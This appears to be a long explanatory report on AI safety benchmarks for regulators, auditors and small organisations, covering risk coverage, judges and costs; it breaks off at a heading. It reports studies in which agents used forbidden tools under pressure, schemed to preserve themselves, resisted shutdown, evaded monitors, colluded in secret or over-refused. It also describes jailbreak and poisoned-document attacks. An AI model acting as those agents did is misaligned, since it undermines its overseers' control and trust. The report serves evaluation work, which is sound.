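# AI safety benchmarks for regulators, auditors and small organisations: coverage, cost and practical use

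## What a safety benchmark is, and who outside the AI companies needs one

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, meant to measure how often an AI system behaves harmfully or could enable harm. Some test for toxic language or bias, others for help with weapons or computer crime. The format comes from older skill benchmarks, in which researchers give every model the same problems and rank the models by score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) distinguishes skill benchmarks, which describe how well a model performs, from safety benchmarks, which rest on somebody's judgement of what counts as harm, and harm depends on who uses the system and where.

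Universities and AI companies write these benchmarks, but many people who now have to rely on them work for neither. A government office has to check what a developer claims about its model, an audit firm has to sign an opinion, and a town council wants a chatbot on its website. All three are "non-specialist institutions", meaning bodies that must use or judge safety tests but are neither AI laboratories nor specialist evaluators. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes automated benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but adds that they cannot meet every objective.

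### One item, from prompt to score

In 2023 New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot for people starting or running a business. When reporters later asked it "are buildings required to accept section 8 vouchers?", it answered no, according to The Markup's *NYC's AI chatbot tells businesses to break the law* (2024). Section 8 is a federal scheme that helps tenants pay rent. New York forbids landlords to turn tenants away for paying with a voucher, so a landlord who followed the advice would have broken the law.

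The reporters' question would make a good benchmark item, although they were not running a benchmark. An item is one question, prompt or task, and this one would consist of the question and a note of the right answer. The harness, the software that runs the test, sends the question to the target model (the model or application under test) and stores the answer. A judge then labels the stored answer. The judge can be a keyword rule, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. A keyword rule would do badly on this item, because a right answer and a wrong one can share nearly every word. A language model or a housing lawyer could identify a wrong answer by comparing it with the note.

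The harness repeats this for every item, and the scoring rule turns the labels into a number. If the benchmark held 200 questions on city law and the judge labelled 30 answers wrong, the error rate would be 15%. A model can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, so evaluators often put each item to it several times and call each attempt a trial. Many safety benchmarks use harmful requests instead of factual questions, and the judge checks whether the model complied.

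Suppliers usually charge for model use by the token, a unit of text equal to roughly three quarters of an English word. The voucher question is about 11 tokens long, and a 150-word answer is about 200. If the judge is also a language model, the institution also pays for it to process both the question and the answer.

The setup above is a question-and-answer test, in which the target model answers a prompt and the judge scores only the answer. In an agent test, the model takes many steps with tools, such as a browser or a command line, and the judge scores its actions. To do this, the model needs a scaffold, which is a program that gives it tools and memory and limits its steps. It usually also needs a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that keeps its mistakes from doing damage outside.

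### What a model can do, and what it tends to do

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is an agent test of 5,874 tasks. Each task gives the model a job and two tools, either of which would finish it. One tool is safe, while the other breaks a rule and comes with instructions that warn the model against using it and describe the damage it would do. The harmful tool only simulates a dangerous capability. When the model tries the safe tool, it gets an error message, and the scenario adds pressure such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. The benchmark measures how readily the model then turns to the harmful tool.

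Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 79.0% under pressure on the researchers' measure of this tendency. The score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tools innocent-sounding names but left the functions and warnings unchanged. Newer models have replaced both, so the figures are of historical interest. The test's design still matters because either tool can complete the task, so the model's choice reflects its inclination rather than its skill.

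A test of this kind measures propensity, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines as a systematic tendency in a model's behaviour, such as a bias. A capability test measures whether the model has the knowledge or skill to do something. WMDP, for example, tests for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Sehwag and colleagues found that a model's general capability was largely independent of its propensity to do harm, so an institution cannot infer one from the other.

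A refusal to answer is a result in a propensity test, and often a welcome one, but in a capability test it can hide the ability being measured, since a model that refuses half the questions about pathogens may be able to answer all of them. Evaluators therefore try to draw out the ability, a practice called capability elicitation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), allows for reworking prompts over several runs to reduce refusals when evaluators want to measure the upper limit of what a model can do. The network, which joins government bodies from ten members including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, treats safeguard tests as separate from capability and propensity tests. In a safeguard test, the tester plays the attacker and tries to get past the protections that the developer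 has put around the model.

### Models, applications and developers

"We tested the AI" can refer to three different things. *Auditing large language models* (2023) distinguishes the model, the applications that other firms build on it, and the organisation that developed it. Testing each one requires different access.

A model is the trained system before anyone adapts it to a particular use. An outsider can test it on benchmark items through the developer's paid interface, if the developer sells access. Checking whether the model has memorised personal data may also require the training data.

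An application is the system the public uses, which consists of the model, its instructions, the documents it searches and any filters the supplier has added. NIST (2025), which tested applications in a pilot programme, defined an application as a system based on generative AI that it could access for testing. Anyone who can use an application can ask it questions, as the reporters did in New York.

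No benchmark can measure the developer's safety procedures. An auditor wants to know who can stop a release, how the company looks for risks, and whether it records its decisions. To find out, the auditor needs documents, interviews with staff and access to premises, normally under a non-disclosure agreement.

Results for one object are weak evidence about the others. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 subject areas, scores a model's truthfulness as a percentage, but *Auditing large language models* warns that even a strong result does not imply truthfulness in a specialised field. New York could have had an excellent truthfulness score for the model underlying MyCity, which ran on Microsoft's cloud platform, and learned nothing from it about how MyCity would answer questions on housing vouchers. Results for an application are also an unreliable guide to the underlying model,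 because the application's instructions and filters can hide abilities that the model has.

Developers' models need testing as well as the applications where the public encounters harm, and the 2023 paper calls the choice between the two a false dichotomy. Some risks appear only in the application, but others, such as those from the choice of training data, are under the developer's control, and a buyer further down the chain can do little about them. Application tests are also less precise. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on evaluation, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each widening of scope, from a model to a system to several agents, adds sources of variation to the final result.

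### Three decisions and the evidence for them

A benchmark score has no consequence until somebody decides what should follow from it. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who build safety benchmarks. One said it is generally unclear what follows from a good or bad result, except that a company gets to say its product is okay. Those working in industry said they base their own safety decisions on attempts to break the system, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. Five interviews are thin evidence about a whole field, but the remark about consequences is hard to dispute. It suggests settling which decision the result will inform before choosing the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly advises evaluators to establish why they are testing before they define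 exactly what they want to measure.

| Institution | Decision | Object | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small organisation | Which chatbot to choose, and whether to switch it on | The application, mainly what it tends to do | Its answers to questions real users will ask; labels from someone who knows the right answers; the same questions put to each rival product; a fresh test after each change |
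| Auditor | What opinion to sign, and with what reservations | Any of the three, as the contract specifies | A written standard for comparison; enough access to check the client's account; independent repeats of key tests; records that another auditor could follow |
| Regulator | Whether to accept a developer's claim, demand more, or test the model itself | The model, mainly what it can do, and the developer's procedures | The exact claim and the threshold behind it; test items and settings; proof of serious elicitation; full transcripts; results from someone other than the developer |

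#### The small organisation

Kamloops, a city in British Columbia, is testing a public chatbot that would answer residents' questions, such as which permits and fees a swimming pool needs. Castanet's *City of Kamloops testing AI tools that would scour documents, provide information* reports that a councillor, Bill Sarai, asked whether an answer that residents act on will hold up when they reach the planning desk. His question comes close to specifying a benchmark. Staff plan to have the chatbot cite the relevant bylaw section and send people to the existing process when it is unsure. Both features would help a tester, and the citations would make answers easy to check.

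Cities spend very different sums on chatbots. New York reportedly spent nearly $600,000 on the foundations of MyCity alone, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", and VICE reported in *NYC’s New Mayor Is Killing the City’s Faulty, Sketchy Chatbot* that it was no longer on the city's website. New Bern, a small city in North Carolina, expected to pay $3,400 for a chatbot and an AI search function together, according to Card's *City of New Bern launches A.I. chatbot*, so a $3,400 test would double the cost of the project. A member of staff there corrects the chatbot by hand when it picks up outdated information, such as the name of a former department head from an old document.

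A hypothetical council in a small US town wants a public chatbot to answer questions about permits, waste collection, local taxes and help with housing. A supplier offers an application that runs on a large company's model and searches the council's own documents. The council has one IT officer, a few colleagues who know the local rules well, and a few thousand dollars. It needs to know how often the chatbot gets those rules wrong, whether someone can deliberately make it produce offensive content on the council's website, and whether it refuses to answer residents' ordinary questions. In the European Union, rules in force since August 2026 would also require the chatbot to identify itself as automated. Whether the underlying model could help design a pathogen matters much less to this decision, because launching the chatbot would hardly change who can use that model.

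#### The auditor

Auditing, in the broad sense used by *Auditing large language models*, is an independent examination that ends in an opinion. In a compliance audit, the auditor compares the client with a set standard. In a risk audit, which is more open-ended, the auditor asks what could go wrong and whether anyone has it under control. Compliance audits are difficult in AI safety because there is often no set standard. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) notes that neither the EU's AI Act, nor NIST's risk framework, nor China's rules for generative AI mandate a specific benchmark. An auditor therefore has to agree on the criteria with the client and state them in the opinion.

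It is also hard for an auditor to have both full access and independence. An internal auditor can see everything but answers to the company's board, while an outside auditor can be blunter but may see only what the client chooses to show. Auditors also need more than testing skill. Guidelines described in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* call for experts in fields from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity. Demand for auditors is still growing, partly because of new laws such as the two on AI evaluators that California's governor signed in September 2026.

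#### The regulator

The European Commission's AI Office is the clearest example of a body outside the AI companies that needs safety benchmarks. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to request technical documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) found that public benchmarks leave some of these risks untested.

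The Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set asked about safety, security and independent outside evaluations. If the answers are insufficient, the Office may evaluate the model itself.

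Doing so takes people and access. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 staff as enforcement began. That is a small team, but the whole field is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says non-profits and government institutes probably have a few hundred dedicated safety evaluation staff between them. On access, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that in May 2026, before the new powers applied, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model and still could not test it.

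Access would not settle everything either. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody obliges them to disclose these as decisions. This matters most for claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. A low score supports such a claim only if the testers seriously tried to get a high one, because weak prompts, too few attempts or a model that refused would also produce a low score.

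A hypothetical national regulator has similar powers but far fewer staff. A developer tells it that a new model stays below the company's own danger thresholds for help with biological weapons and for cyberattacks. The developer provides a table of benchmark scores and a summary of its procedures. The regulator can demand more documents and has a handful of technical staff, but it has no laboratory and no biologist with weapons expertise. It has to decide whether the scores support the claim, what else to ask for, and whether to run its own test or pay someone else to run one.

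## Which risks existing benchmarks cover

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) lists 195 AI safety benchmarks released since 2018 and finds that the best-known ones concentrate on risks that researchers have long known how to test. Even this many benchmarks may therefore not cover the risk that a particular institution cares about.

### Nine risks and how benchmarks test them

The table lists one or two benchmarks for each of nine common risks. All are public, meaning that their developers have released either the test items or enough code or detail about the method for others to repeat the test. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get round a model's refusals.

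| Risk | Benchmark | What an item looks like | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content and jailbreaks | HarmBench | A request for something harmful, put directly or wrapped in a jailbreak | 510 requests |
| Bias | BBQ | A short scene about two people, with a question that tempts the model to rely on a stereotype | 58,492 questions |
| Privacy leakage | AgentLeak | A job for several agents that handle health, financial, legal or company records; the judge looks for data that went where it should not | 1,000 scenarios |
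| False statements | TruthfulQA | A question that invites a common misconception | 817 questions (790 in a later version) |
| Over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) | OR-Bench | A harmless request that resembles a harmful one | About 80,000 requests |
| Chemical and biological knowledge | WMDP | A multiple-choice question on knowledge useful for making weapons | 3,668 questions, including those on cybersecurity |
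| | SOSBench | A request for specific technical help with something dangerous | 3,000 requests |
| Cyber capability | CySecBench | A request for help with an attack, rated from a flat refusal to a complete answer with working code | 12,662 requests |
| Harmful agent actions | AgentHarm | A harmful job, such as fraud, that takes two to eight tools | 110 tasks, or 440 with variations |
| | OpenAgentSafety | A job with real tools, sometimes quite innocent, that the agent could do in a harmful way | 356 tasks |
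| Deception and loss of control | PropensityBench | A job that the model can finish with a safe tool or a forbidden one, under pressure | 5,874 tasks |
| | RepliBench | A step that a model would need to take to copy itself to another computer | 86 tasks |

Some benchmark items are very different from real use. One BBQ item mentions a doctor with two patients, one slim and one obese, and asks which has had healthy habits recently. The text does not say, so a model that picks the slim patient is relying on a stereotype. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* points out that the medical questions people actually ask are quite unlike this one.

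Agent tests are closer to real work than question-and-answer tests, and they catch harms that those tests would miss. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveys 40 agent tests. It reports that in OpenAgentSafety, even innocent requests led to unsafe behaviour in 50–86% of the tasks where the agent had a chance to do harm. In AgentLeak, a tester who read only the agents' final output would have missed 41.7% of the privacy violations, because the agents also leaked data in their messages to one another.

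Two benchmarks for the same risk can also give opposite impressions. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and scored them from 0 to 100, where 100 is safest. Google's models scored 97.2 on HarmBench's requests for help with chemical or biological harm. They scored 24.6 on SOSBench, where the requests are specific enough for the answers to be of practical use. A regulator that had run only HarmBench would have considered chemical and biological risk covered and the result good.

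These are worst-case scores. The researchers reworded each item in several ways, placed it in an invented workplace scenario, and kept only the model's lowest result. They left the original wording out of the score because models may have seen public items in training. The rewording adds some error, since a human checker found that 17% of a sample of 96 altered items no longer tested the same harm.

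The same dashboard shows why over-refusal needs its own benchmark. Mistral's models scored 98.8 on a set of legitimate security questions, meaning they answered nearly all of them, but only 7.6 on CySecBench. Anthropic's models were safer, scoring 52.6 on CySecBench, but scored only 54.6 on the legitimate questions. A reader who saw only the CySecBench scores would miss this loss of ordinary usefulness.

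Testers can also run the same benchmark in different ways. Emmerson and colleagues used AgentHarm's tasks but gave the models no tools, so their version measures whether a model agrees to help, not what it would do as an agent. An institution that finds "AgentHarm" in a developer's report should ask which version the developer ran.

### Known risks and unknown ones

Coverage also depends on whether a benchmark looks for familiar failures or for new ones. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* sorts 210 benchmarks according to whether safety testers are aware of a risk and whether anyone understands it. That gives four classes:

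- Known knowns (170 benchmarks, or 81%). Researchers have documented the failure and test for it with fixed prompts. ToxiGen, which tests for toxic text, belongs here, as do collections of old jailbreaks.
- Known unknowns (33). Researchers expect the failure but cannot say exactly what form it will take, so the benchmark searches for new examples. Jade, for instance, looks for new patterns of attack within familiar kinds of harm.
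- Unknown knowns (5). Specialists elsewhere understand the problem well, but safety testers have overlooked it. CARNOVEL tests what happens when a system meets data unlike the data it learned from, a problem that machine-learning researchers have studied for years.
- Unknown unknowns (2). Nobody foresaw the failure. LLMArena puts several agents together and watches what happens, which is how its developers found agents following one another like a herd.

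The researchers found the benchmarks by searching conference papers and preprints for keywords such as "safety", "bias" and "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). One of them coded each benchmark and another checked the coding. After 160 benchmarks, they found nothing new in further batches, but they continued to 210 to make sure. This is a sensible way to find out what kinds of benchmark exist, but it does not produce a random sample, and the researchers describe their counts as indicative. The 81% could be off by a fair amount without changing the overall conclusion.

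The imbalance is understandable, because a fixed set of test items has to target a known failure. Once somebody discovers a new failure and publishes prompts that trigger it, the next benchmark for that failure will count as a known known. But the imbalance limits what a good score can mean. A model that passes tests from the largest class has avoided the failures that people had already thought of, and the institution still has to ask what else could go wrong in its own case. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks specify which risks they leave out, so few help with that question.

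### How Bench-2-CoP measured the gap

The coding above gives little information about subject matter, since a bias test and a bioweapons test can both be known knowns. *Bench-2-CoP* measures coverage by subject, using the risk list in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which turns the AI Act's duties for developers into concrete commitments. The code lists four large-scale risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities that contribute to these risks, such as the ability to evade human oversight or a tendency to hallucinate (state false information as fact).

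The researchers read the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies reported. They chose six benchmarks to analyse, including a newer one that none of the companies had reported. Two of the six, BBQ and TruthfulQA, are safety benchmarks. The other four test general knowledge or reasoning. One of these four, the multiple-choice exam MMLU, supplied 59% of the 194,955 questions.

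There were too many questions to label by hand, so the researchers used a language model. Human experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions with every capability and propensity that each one tested. The researchers then tried three models on the same sample and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with the experts most often, to label the full set. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

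It found 104,640 questions on hallucination, 56,249 on bias and 36,258 on unreliable performance. No other category reached 10,000. Offensive cyber capability had 31 questions, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability had 17 in total, and autonomy had 5. Five categories had none: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion between AI systems, and conflict between AI systems. The researchers also calculated each category's share of questions within each benchmark and averaged those shares, so that MMLU would not dominate the results. Hallucination still came first with 61.6%, then unreliable performance with 31.2% and bias with 17.2%. The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can carry several labels.

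The paper then groups the labels under the code's four large-scale risks. Harmful manipulation accounts for 88.2% of the questions, chemical and biological harm for 1.7%, cyber offence for 0.8% and loss of control for 0.4%. These percentages depend heavily on the researchers' judgement, because the code does not specify which capabilities belong to which risk. Nearly all of the 88.2% consists of questions on hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. The 0.4% for loss of control also overstates coverage, because 813 of the 844 questions are labelled "misalignment" and most of those are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories. Only 31 of the nearly 195,000 questions in total carry any other loss-of-control label.

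### How far to trust a model's labels

A kappa of 0.75 is respectable, but it mostly reflects the common categories. If Gemini's counts are roughly right, the entire set had 48 questions on cyber, chemical and biological capability, and a sample of 597 most likely contained none of them. The check against human experts therefore shows very little about how well Gemini recognises the rare categories, which matter most to the paper's argument.

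Some of the labels also look wrong. Gemini labelled 9,502 questions as tests of a model's ability to handle images, sound or video, but the paper acknowledges that most of them only describe something visual in words, as a geometry question does. Gemini also labelled about 1,850 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, as measuring a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways. A labelling error seems far more likely than the paper's explanation, which is that the exam's designers gave harmful use a high priority.

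The zeros are easier to believe, because multiple-choice exams are poorly suited to testing whether a model escapes supervision. But they follow from the choice of benchmarks. The six include no agent tests, and they leave out HarmBench, WMDP and SecureBio, a biology test that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported. The researchers say they wanted to examine what developers commonly offer as public evidence, and were not claiming that no other tests existed. The finding therefore describes what large developers were publishing in 2025, and does not prove that nobody can test for loss of control.

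### Newer tests for loss of control

Most of the five empty categories now have at least one benchmark. RepliBench covers self-replication, with tasks such as stealing a model's own parameters and obtaining computing power. SHADE-Arena tests evasion of oversight by giving an agent an ordinary job and a secret harmful one to finish without alerting a monitor. PostTrainBench, which is in Solanke's catalogue, covers one part of automated AI research by testing whether agents can carry out the later stages of a model's training by themselves. ColludeBench tests for secret cooperation between agents in pricing and auctions. Conflict between AI systems still has little coverage, and Li and colleagues found no benchmark for failures that spread from one agent to the next.

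Li and colleagues count six benchmarks that deal mainly with autonomy and control, all from 2025 or 2026. The count is based on one researcher's reading, with language models used only to flag doubtful cases. All six benchmarks run in sandboxes rather than realistic workplaces. Five measure only safety, so an agent that did nothing would look safe. Only one had been peer reviewed at the time of the survey.

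Their results can also depend heavily on the test set-up. In one of the six, which tests whether agents scheme to preserve themselves or gain resources, removing a single tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. In another, Grok 4, an xAI model that newer versions have since replaced, resisted shutdown in 97% of trials. Such results are worth taking seriously as warnings about a particular set-up, but are much weaker as estimates of how a model would behave in a different one.

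*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reaches a similar judgement. It finds some converging support for certain properties that could lead to loss of control, finds mixed evidence for others, and calls for better evaluations. It also cites a warning from other researchers, who compare work on scheming with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which scientists were too quick to see human-like reasoning in their subjects.

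The newer tests have been slow to reach the tools that outsiders can easily use. The 2026 dashboard by Emmerson and colleagues, built around the EU code, lists eleven tests under harmful manipulation and one under loss of control. In the loss-of-control test, the model chooses between fixed answers about whether it wants power, resources or survival. Its answers are weak evidence of what it would do with tools and an opportunity. The researchers acknowledge that coverage is uneven and that evaluation costs limit what they can include.

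The gap has narrowed, mainly in the research literature. An institution that wants to test for loss of control can now find published tasks, but it will have to run agents in a sandbox to use them, and it cannot assume the results will apply in other settings.

### How the choice of risk list changes the answer

Whether a risk counts as covered depends on which list of risks is used. Li and colleagues sort agent benchmarks into ten risks, several of which are missing from the EU code's list of capabilities and propensities, which the code describes as incomplete. The table compares the two lists. Its middle column gives the number of questions in *Bench-2-CoP*, and its last column gives the number of benchmarks that deal mainly with the risk. The figures therefore show where each list places a risk, but their sizes cannot be compared between columns.

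| Risk | EU code, with questions in *Bench-2-CoP* | Ten agent risks, with benchmarks in Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks of private data | No entry | Own category: 6 |
| Hidden instructions in documents or web pages | No entry | Own category: 5 |
| False statements | Tendency to hallucinate: 104,640 | Part of robustness, where a false belief leads to a wrong action: 0 |
| Bias | Discriminatory bias: 56,249 | No entry |
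| Help with chemical or biological weapons | One of four main risks: 17 on the capability itself | Part of direct misuse, along with fraud and cybercrime: 4 |
| Loss of control | One of four main risks: 844 | Autonomy and control: 6 |

False statements are the best-covered problem on one list but have no dedicated benchmark on the other. The EU code gives weapons their own heading, which makes a lack of tests easy to see, but the agent list groups them with fraud, so a benchmark can count as covering that heading without mentioning pathogens.

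The number of benchmarks counted for a risk also depends on how the risk is defined. The EU code defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), and lists misalignment with human intent as a possible cause. Li and colleagues put misalignment in a separate category, for agents that reach a target by breaking rules they were meant to respect. That category has four benchmarks. Under the EU's wider definition, all four would count towards loss of control, raising its total from six to ten.

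Other lists are based on the content of a model's output. AIR-Bench, which uses categories that matter to regulators in different countries, reports separate refusal rates for self-harm, hate, sexual content and violent extremism. None of these is among the EU code's four main risks, though a school or a council would probably rank them near the top. According to *LITMUS* (2026), the usual headings in general risk lists are bias and fairness, privacy and security, malicious misuse, and technical reliability. It cites the MIT AI Risk Repository as a broad catalogue that combines many earlier lists.

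Researchers working from the same EU code can disagree about which tests cover a given risk. *Bench-2-CoP* counts every hallucination question towards harmful manipulation. Emmerson and colleagues instead chose tests such as one that has the model play a persuader with an unethical goal, and another that checks whether it flatters users or steers them into staying longer. They matched each benchmark to a specific harm in the MIT repository, then matched that harm to a legal category. This makes the mapping easier to challenge, because a critic can point to the step that went wrong.

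Institutions should list their own risks before looking for benchmarks. Auditors should include this list in the criteria stated in their opinion, since "we tested all major risks" does not specify which risks were tested.

### What the council and the regulator can use

Of the council's three worries about its hypothetical chatbot, the most important is wrong answers about local matters such as permits and waste collection, and no benchmark in the table above covers it. TruthfulQA has no questions about the town's services. A general benchmark is unlikely to include them, because local rules differ from town to town and change every year. The council will have to write its own test questions, with help from the staff who know the answers.

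Existing benchmarks cover offensive content better. HarmBench and AIR-Bench both contain suitable requests, and the council can use those about hate and sexual content and skip those about weapons. It should send them to the chatbot itself rather than to the underlying model.

OR-Bench covers only part of the third worry, that the chatbot will refuse ordinary questions. It tests whether a chatbot refuses harmless questions that sound slightly dangerous, such as how to dispose of old pesticide. It would not catch a chatbot that turns down a question about swimming pools because it could not find the right document. Solanke found that 165 of the 195 catalogued benchmarks are in English only, so if many residents write in Spanish, the council will have to translate items or write new ones.

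Another risk, which the council may not have considered, is that somebody could plant text in the documents its chatbot searches. In tests with PoisonedRAG, a benchmark for this kind of attack, five planted texts among millions produced the attacker's chosen answer 91–99% of the time. The risk is small if the chatbot searches only pages written by staff, but it grows if the chatbot also searches comments from the public.

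The regulator has a harder job because the developer's claim is about what the model can do. WMDP tests knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but it may no longer distinguish between models. All nine developers scored below 10 out of 100 in the dashboard by Emmerson and colleagues, where a low score means that a model knows the dangerous answers. The worst-case rule exaggerates how much the models know, since it counts a lucky guess on any version of a question as knowledge, but the scores are still too close together to help the regulator much. SOSBench distinguishes between the models better, but it measures whether they agree to help rather than what they can do.

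The claim about cyberattacks has the same problem, because CySecBench also gives a model credit for refusing. WMDP's cybersecurity questions test knowledge but don't require the model to apply it. To learn whether the model can carry out an attack, the regulator needs an agent test in which the model tries to break into a computer system.

None of the benchmarks in the table measures whether a person would get further towards making a weapon in a laboratory with the model's help than without it. The wording of developers' thresholds for biological weapons often suggests that they concern this kind of practical help. If the developer's threshold does, the regulator cannot check the claim with a public benchmark and will have to ask the developer for studies with human participants.

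## How a benchmark turns model answers into a score

Every safety score depends on five design choices: the test items, the prompt format, how the harness collects answers, the judge that labels them, and the rule that turns those labels into a number. Changing any of these can change the score even if the model stays the same.

### Writing the items

Developers can write items by hand, collect them from real users, or generate them with a language model. Writing by hand is slow, but the writer can check each item and record the right answer. A language model can generate items quickly and cheaply, but somebody still has to check them, and models often refuse to write the harmful requests that safety benchmarks need.

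Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had to vary their test requests both with a language model and by hand for *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. The researchers, who work for public bodies in Canada and Singapore, started with 50 requests about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. GPT-4o mini adapted each one to five other settings by changing names, places and currencies, which gave 300 requests in all. When they tried this with 39 requests about violence, crime and self-harm, the model refused in several cases, so they wrote those variations themselves. That set came to only 56 requests.

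Developers must also decide whether the items stay fixed. Fixed items let an institution compare this year's model with last year's, but a newer model may have been trained on them. Some benchmarks avoid this by automatically rewriting a set of starting prompts into new, more complex ones. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends this approach for finding unfamiliar failures. But a worse score may then only mean that the new items were harder.

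### Fixing the format and collecting the answers

For a multiple-choice question, the benchmark software compares the letter the model chose with an answer key, so marking is free and requires no interpretation. Open questions are closer to how people use a chatbot, but a judge has to mark the answers.

A model can also score badly on multiple-choice questions for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, the software running the bias test BBQ accepted only a single token, A, B or C, as the answer. A small DeepSeek model often began with "Okay" instead, so its accuracy was near zero. That score reflects the model's failure to follow the format and is not evidence of bias.

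For open questions, the tester has to set a maximum answer length. The same researchers allowed 512 tokens on most benchmarks and 256 on one. A limit saves money, but it can cut off an answer before the harmful part or before a warning that would have changed the label.

Testers also choose the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next token, which makes a run easier to repeat. The supplier's default setting is closer to what users get, but testers then need to run each item several times.

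Collecting answers to harmful requests can also get an institution's account suspended. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) left commercial models out of its tests partly because suppliers often suspended accounts that submitted such requests. It is worth asking the supplier for permission first.

### Comparing the judges

Three papers give a rough idea of how the main types of judge compare. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares a keyword rule and GPT-4 with three human experts on 100 answers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, compares trained classifiers with several kinds of language-model judge, including a "multi-agent" judge that assesses each answer over several rounds. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people labelled 90 answers so that the researchers could compare their labels with each other and with a language model's.

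| Judge | Price and speed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | Almost free and immediate | 62% (*Fragility*) |
| Trained classifier, here Llama Guard | 47 times faster than the multi-agent judge, with one eighteenth of the tokens | Kappa 0.80; attack success rate off by 8.33 points (*SoK*) |
| Language model, one prompt | Tokens for every question and answer | 92% (*Fragility*); 86.7%, kappa 0.71 (*EUDAIMONIA*) |
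| Language model, multi-agent | The slowest and most expensive automatic judge here | Attack success rate off by 0.34 points (*SoK*) |
| People | The slowest and most expensive of all | 88.9% with each other, kappa 0.76 (*EUDAIMONIA*) |

Each paper used different answers, so only figures from the same paper are directly comparable.

Keyword rules usually look for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". If an answer contains none, the rule counts it as harmful, even if it is useless or harmless. The percentages in *Fragility* imply that its keyword rule wrongly flagged 33 of 62 safe answers, while GPT-4 flagged three. Each missed five of the 38 unsafe answers.

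A language model is not necessarily a better judge than a keyword rule. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a judge misses unsafe answers or flags safe ones. A rule that checked only how an answer began scored 0.74 on HarmBench's human-labelled answers. On another benchmark, StrongREJECT, a plain language-model judge scored from 0.07 to 0.58, depending on the model used.

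The main advantages of a classifier are speed and repeatability. Llama Guard is an open model that anyone can download, so an auditor can rerun a test years later with the same judge. This is harder with commercial models, which suppliers update and withdraw, sometimes without notice. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) chose Llama Guard over GPT-4 for its repeatability and because it raised the fewest false alarms, although GPT-4 agreed with human experts more often.

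Language-model judges are more flexible because the tester can describe the harm in ordinary words, but their results depend on the wording. In *SoK*, the attack success rate from a judge prompted for a simple yes or no differed from the rate based on human judgements by 11.66 points, a larger error than Llama Guard's. Typical mistakes came from opening words such as "sure" or from harmful content inside a fictional story.

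Human labels are the standard for checking other judges, but people disagree too. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 answers and agreed on 93.4% of them. Three language models agreed with one or other expert on between 88.5% and 97.1% of answers, so a judge could hardly do much better by this measure. The main problem with human labelling is the time it takes. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark in South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 answers, only 5% of the total. Most institutions will therefore want an automatic judge to label the full set and people to label a sample.

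### Where good agreement breaks down

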